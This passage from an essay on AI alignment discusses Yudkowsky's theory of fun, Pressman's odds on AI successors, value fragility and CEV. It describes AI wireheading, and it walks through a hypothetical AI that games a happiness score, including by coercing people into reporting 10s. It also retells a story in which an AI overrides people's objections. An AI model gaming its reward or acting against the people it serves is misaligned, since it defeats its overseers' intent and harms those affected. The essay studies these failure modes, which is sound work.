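Pressman gives boredom about 90%. Language models tend to get stuck in loops, because each repetition of a word makes another more likely, so a working agent needs some way to break out of them. He thinks human boredom is largely a mechanism of this kind, operating over many timescales, and that it also pushes us to explore when we have stopped learning. He holds back the last 10% because we wouldn't value some versions of boredom.

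Pressman gives an 80% chance that AIs will avoid wireheading, or tampering with their own reward instead of doing the task. A capable planner will notice that this is the easiest way to get the reward. But people can plan how to get heroin, and they mostly choose not to take it because they have learned to fear what it does. Pressman would train AIs on tasks with checkable results, where cheating at one stage ruins the rest of the plan. He is also encouraged that developers ran into the problem early, since they may have to solve it before they can build a general agent. He gives continual learning 90%, because the successful agents he knows of, including several that play *Minecraft*, already choose what to learn next.

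Pressman adds an 80% chance that the AIs would be conscious and a 90% chance that there would be more than one. He is 99% sure that AIs that wanted to have fun would care about each other, because they would want to have it together. Multiplying all six figures gives 46%, which he calls "basically a coinflip". He lowers it to one in three because his list is incomplete. He says readers should take these personal estimates seriously but not literally.

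Pressman then multiplies the chances of failure and gets about 4 in 10 million for a paperclipper, a future that keeps nothing of value. This assumes the six failures are independent, but one bad training process could easily cause several of them. It also requires all six to happen together, while Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that one could be enough. By that standard, Pressman's figures imply a chance of about two in three that the future would go badly wrong.

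Pressman imagines a choice between a thirty-year pause in AI development, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilization, and carrying on, with a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and build a civilization 70% as valuable as ours could have been. He would still carry on, though he calls deliberately bringing about that outcome an atrocity. The 70% is stipulated, and it matters less than it seems to, because 10% is smaller than 15% and carrying on would therefore put less of the long-run future at risk even if the successors were worth nothing. Pressman says he would choose the pause if he expected a paperclipper, but that doesn't follow from his figures.

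Yudkowsky hasn't changed his mind about boredom. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, considers an AI that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. It argues that by default the AI won't experience boredom, and that if it did, different things would bore it from those that bore us. This is a good reply to anyone who expects the AI to feel that it has wasted its life making cubes. Pressman instead expects that engineers will have to build in a way of breaking loops. But an AI that was excellent at breaking loops could still go on making cubes, because every new cube is progress towards its goal.

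### Are trained models drawn at random?

Step 3 fitted the AI of 2009 better than it fits today's. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so whatever goals they end up with are not a random draw from all possible goals. Pressman argues that different models represent the world in similar ways once they are large enough, and he takes this as evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of minds with little in common. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* objected that Pressman lacks nuance about which features of minds converge and which depend on accident, and that one of the papers he cites has a subtler result than he suggests.

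Pressman concedes that similar concepts don't guarantee similar goals, and a model can represent what people value without acting on it. Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be piles of "messily interconnected kludges" with no clearly separate goal. Their eventual goals would depend on how they resolved their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct goals in the same way.

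The argument can drop the word "random" and rely on the weaker claim that training will miss something essential, but it then depends on how fragile value is. Carlsmith says "extremal Goodhart" is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. If two scoring rules agree about ordinary cases, a weak search for high scores on one will usually find things that score well on the other. A very powerful search covers far stranger possibilities, where the rules may no longer agree, and the top scorer on one may score no better on the other than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone would still have to show when and why the rules stop agreeing.

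He then points out that the argument also applies to humans, who are themselves piles of kludges reflecting on their conflicting values. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about the best kind of pleasure, and each might then regard the other's universe as a waste. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that people couldn't trust their own future selves after reading a persuasive book.

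Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. One could avoid the conclusion by assuming that human values converge on reflection, but he calls that a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If differences in values between humans destroy less value than the argument implies, the same may be true of differences between us and some AIs. It is uncertain how far this helps, because people share bodies and genes as well as a culture, and a language model shares only the culture.

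### Who would count as a worthy successor?

Some people would welcome the right kind of replacement. Daniel Faggella, the head of an AI research company, has described what TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* calls an "AGI-spawned" successor to humanity. In the "Worthy Successor" series on his podcast, The Trajectory, which ended with *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Faggella needn't be making the error of subtraction, because anyone who asks which successors would deserve this accepts that some would not.

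Yudkowsky appeared on The Trajectory podcast in January 2025, in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, part of a separate series on governing AI. Pressman reports that he described a good future there as one containing "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". This is very close to his 2009 list. It includes consciousness and sympathy, and replaces boredom with "fun". It doesn't mention humans, so Yudkowsky could accept many of the successors that Faggella's guests might propose. He would disagree with anyone who expected to get one without aiming for it. Hans Moravec came close to expecting that. According to Pressman, Moravec argued that we should be indifferent to machines replacing us, because competition would eventually push human and machine minds towards the same form.

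The short formula also leaves out how the successors come to power. A civilization could satisfy it even after killing everyone alive today, which Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of friendliness rules out.

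## Can a theory of fun tell an AI what to aim for?

A theory of fun might persuade the designers of an AI to choose its goals carefully, help them find faults in a proposed goal, or supply the goal itself. Yudkowsky claims that it persuades them to take care, but not that it supplies the goal. He addresses *31 Laws of Fun* to the "would-be author or futurist", and leaves it as an exercise to satisfy every law at once. Some of his advice applies only to fiction. For example, he tells writers that a story can't do without pain entirely, but he doesn't decide whether a real civilization should abolish it completely.

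The laws are better suited to finding faults, because many of them describe a way a pleasant-sounding world can go wrong. One reader of the post suggested that listing what to leave out would be quicker than describing a whole world, since people presumably object to fewer things than they like or don't mind. A novelist could work from such a list by filling the gaps with common sense, but an AI would fill them with whatever scored highest.

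### Three repairs to a bad target

Suppose a designer wants an AI to maximise reported happiness (an invented example, not Yudkowsky's). Everyone rates each day from 0 to 10, and the AI tries to get the highest total. We can test this target by looking for a world that scores well but breaks one of the laws of fun. If we find one, we add a term to the target that rules it out, then look for another.

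The AI could get a perfect score by making people afraid to answer anything but 10. Their lives would be like the heaven of endless hymns, which nobody dares to call dull. To prevent this, the designer counts a rating only if it matches what the person feels, which the AI checks by scanning their brain.

Now the AI keeps everyone in bed and stimulates their brains so that they sincerely feel like a 10. They never meet anything new or difficult, so this world breaks the laws about novelty and challenge. The designer adds a rule that a day counts only if the person spends it on something hard that they haven't done before.

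The AI responds with a brilliant new video game every morning. People love the games and have to work at them, but nothing they do one day affects the next, which violates Yudkowsky's law against lives made of disconnected episodes. The designer adds a requirement that what people do must have lasting effects on their lives.

The AI then plots every life like a novel. It arranges each step, so that a failure at twenty leads to a friendship at thirty and a discovery at forty. The target is much better than the first version, but this world still breaks the law that people should make their own destinies.

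One bad world that scores well is enough to reject a target. To approve the target, the designer would have to know that no bad world scores well. People can check only the worlds they think of, while a powerful AI would search far more. Yudkowsky also allows for laws beyond the 31 he lists, so a target could pass all 31 and still lead to a world without jokes. And some of the laws could be wrong. If people need less novelty than Yudkowsky thinks, the designer may have rejected a good world.

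### An AI with 107 precautions

In January 2009 Yudkowsky published "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story about an AI that gets almost everything right. Its designer wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including that it must never want to lie, arrange people's lives from outside or tamper with their minds. It becomes extremely powerful over about three hours.

A married man called Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell with a beautiful woman who is five minutes old. The AI tells him that it has made him young again and that his body will repair any injury. He and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology for themselves. But the AI has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it doesn't want to do. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women to another place far away, and created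 ideal partners for both.

This world does well on many of the laws. People have hard work to do with their own hands, the work has lasting results, and the AI doesn't stay to overshadow them. But it breaks the law against artificially perfect partners, and it breaks up families against their will. The precaution about minds helped cause this, because the AI took the best option left. Another precaution makes the AI die once 90% of people have asked it to. The figure is 89.8% when Stephen adds his request, but the AI has already finished its work.

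Stephen's objections make no difference. The AI can already predict all his arguments and knows how people would have wanted it to be programmed, but it says, "I was not programmed to care." Its designer realised that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy, so the precautions don't include a veto for Stephen.

Some readers tried to write a better wish. One suggested asking for a future in which they would not regret the wish, and another replied that the genie would remove their capacity for regret. Others thought Stephen's new world sounded fine, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. Their reaction weakens the story as a demonstration that one missing value ruins everything, but Stephen still lost a life he preferred.

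### Asking people what they would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already proposed a way to avoid writing the list. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. For harder questions, the AI would model people's minds in enough detail to predict how their views would change.

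The AI would also have to track how far to trust these predictions. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for uncertainty about what somebody would end up wanting, "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Wishes are coherent when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He wanted the AI to require much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to steer them away from one. If the predictions were too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut down. He was still revising the details, and the essay includes a correction to its own rules about coherence.

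Yudkowsky argues against writing human values directly into an AI because a list could leave many of them out. If human values were a sum of 245 components, a list of ten commandments that transferred ten of them perfectly would still leave the AI indifferent to the other 235. By the same arithmetic, thirty-one laws of fun would leave out 214.

The essay sketches a "Nice Place to Live", with a few background rules that people can understand. Yudkowsky keeps this sketch out of the AI's starting instructions because it is complicated, may be wrong and would be hard to remove later. If people would want such rules, a good process should find them without being given them. He discouraged arguments about what the process would produce by requiring members of his mailing list to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute before they could spend 48 hours on them.

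Fun theory can still help people judge the result. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A judge who knew fun theory would recognise a world of people lying in bed with stimulated brains as a failure. But Yudkowsky also expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, so the judge couldn't reject a world just because it was shocking.

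The main objection to the proposal is that people's extrapolated wishes may not agree. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might form a coherent group and vote to exclude the other 20%. The group might also let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He won't add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thinks programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He would let the programmers switch the AI off, and perhaps try up to three versions. If there is no agreement at all, the AI should fail safely, but humanity would then lack its help while other people kept building their own AIs.

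### Stable rules and the role of the AI

Even an AI that knew what people wanted could spoil it by fitting its help too closely to what they do. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. In one sense you did 99.975% of the work, but in another your work made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had stayed in bed. An AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do would leave you with $1,999,750. It gives you 4,000 times as much money as the first AI but interferes less, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer.

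If you earn *e* dollars, the AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 leaves you with the larger of *e* and 1,000,000, and the AI that pays everyone $1,000,000 leaves you with *e* + 1,000,000. A goal defined only by how much money people end up with leaves out why somebody might prefer the flat payment. The designer also has to care about how the AI makes its decisions.

This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's law that a better world should run on stable rules that are the same for everyone. He points out that people pray to gods for special treatment, but when they build an aeroplane they learn how gravity works instead of praying to it. An AI that followed this law would put most of its effort into choosing good rules and then leave people to use them.

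One reader doubted that the rules could be that simple, because a rule against fatal accidents would need something intelligent to recognise when one was about to happen. People would then be living with a mind that only looked like a law of nature. Another commenter replied that judges also think in complicated ways, but we find them fairly predictable because we think in similar ways. That is less reassuring if the judge is an AI that doesn't think as we do. Stable rules can also be bad. In "Failed Utopia #4-2", for example, the AI leaves guards in the air to prevent lethal violence and then disappears, but the men are still on Mars.

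### Whose fun?

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, commented on *In Praise of Boredom* to ask whether its idea of boredom was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He said that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they get money, status and sex. They may want a new car every year or a promotion every two years, but as a sign of status, not because they expect to learn anything.

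A reader replied that these lives vary more than they appear to from a distance, and that the same people would find repeating a video game level unbearable. The reader also suggested that people may value novelty when they think about their lives as a whole, even if they don't pursue it from day to day. This reply helps Yudkowsky, who was asking how boredom should work in the long run. But another reader pointed out that some people enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. These players would use far fewer resources than people who always need a more complicated game. The reader asked whether a fair AI would split the resources equally between the two groups, which the laws don't settle.

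Cold Takes' *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* offers a little evidence about how widely people share a taste in utopias. It describes a survey of several hundred people in which every utopia averaged below 4 out of 5. The averages don't show whether everybody was lukewarm or some people loved a world that others hated. Either way, a description that appeals to its author may not appeal to most other people.

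Roko, a commenter on Yudkowsky's guide to the series, argued that a human mind can hold only a finite amount of information about what it wants, and that a group shares even less. Roko thought that satisfying the obvious shared wishes, such as an end to ageing and boring jobs, would produce something like Banks's Culture, which differs from today's world by only a small amount of information. In Roko's view, anyone who tried to improve on it much further would be "absorbing noise from their environment" and treating the noise as a preference.

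Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that a short formula for pi determines its ten-thousandth digit, although nobody can see the digit by looking at the formula. Similarly, people's values might determine what they should want in the far future, even if they can't imagine it now. Roko answered that later results might depend on trivial things, such as our hormone levels when we made the first wish, and that the hundredth digit hardly changes the value of pi anyway. Nesov responded that a computer calculating a million digits is no more affected by random noise than one calculating a hundred, and that each later digit might matter a great deal when it was reached.

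Nesov shows that a finite set of values could guide an endless future, but not that human values are enough like a formula to do so. Roko's worry resembles what Yudkowsky calls spread. Under the 2004 proposal, an AI that found a lot of spread should leave people's options open.

### Do language models already have the answer?

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that one part of the problem had turned out easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected. Its researchers had often described how hard it is to specify a function that rates outcomes as people would. Barnett thought OpenAI's language model GPT-4 came close to providing one. If you describe an outcome and ask whether it is good or bad, GPT-4's answer is about as reliable as an ordinary person's. It also usually does what people mean, not just what they literally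 say.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to care. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because more information has to end up in the AI's preferences. "Failed Utopia #4-2" supports his account of his earlier views, since the AI in the story understands Stephen perfectly.

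But Barnett had explicitly said that he wasn't accusing anyone of thinking AIs would fail to understand us, and that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cares. His point was that developers can use its judgements. The AI in the story understands people only after its goal is fixed, while developers can consult a language model before they build anything more powerful. One participant objected that you could also phone a random person and ask what is good, which nobody would call progress on alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know enough about its decisions, while a language model could be part of the AI itself.

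On Barnett's argument, fun theory is easier to use as a check, because a model could compare thousands of imagined worlds with the laws. But this doesn't make the model's ratings a safe target, because an AI searching for the world with the highest rating might find one that the model has rated wrongly. A year later, Barnett put more weight on the observation that language models generally carry out instructions as their users intended, without taking them to a destructive extreme. That is evidence about ordinary use, and a much more powerful optimiser might behave differently.

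How accurate the target has to be depends on what counts as success. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a near-best future is a very narrow target, which people are unlikely to hit unless somebody works hard to find out what is best. Its example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, which could still fall far short of the best possible future. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) explains this partly by treating value as a product of several factors. To take invented numbers, a future that achieved 80% on each of ten factors would have only about 11% of the possible value (0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11).

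Forethought defines these percentages by comparing gambles. It counts one future as twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the better one, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise, is as good as getting the other for certain. So anyone who thinks the common-sense utopia has 11% of the possible value should be willing to give it up for a 12% chance of the best future and an 88% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they think the common-sense utopia already has most of the possible value. For them the target is much wider, and it is wider still for someone who only wants an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

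### What developers write down now

AI companies now describe in prose the behaviour they want. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude sets out how Claude should act and why. OpenAI has a similar public document called the Model Spec.

Documents like these mainly describe how an AI should behave, not what the best possible future would contain. A model that mostly follows its users' instructions also leaves most questions about a good life to them. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky similarly advised humans who want to help a friend not to act on a guess about the friend's deeper wishes if the friend wouldn't readily agree with it. But he thought an AI powerful enough to grant a fatal wish would have to look further ahead.

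In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns against giving an AI a list of moral principles. He thought people who proposed such lists were picturing their effect on an attentive human student, who already has the emotions needed to make sense of them. Barnett's argument suggests that a language model can make sense of such principles too. Yudkowsky's other worry remains, because a model could accurately explain a complete theory of fun and still not act on it.
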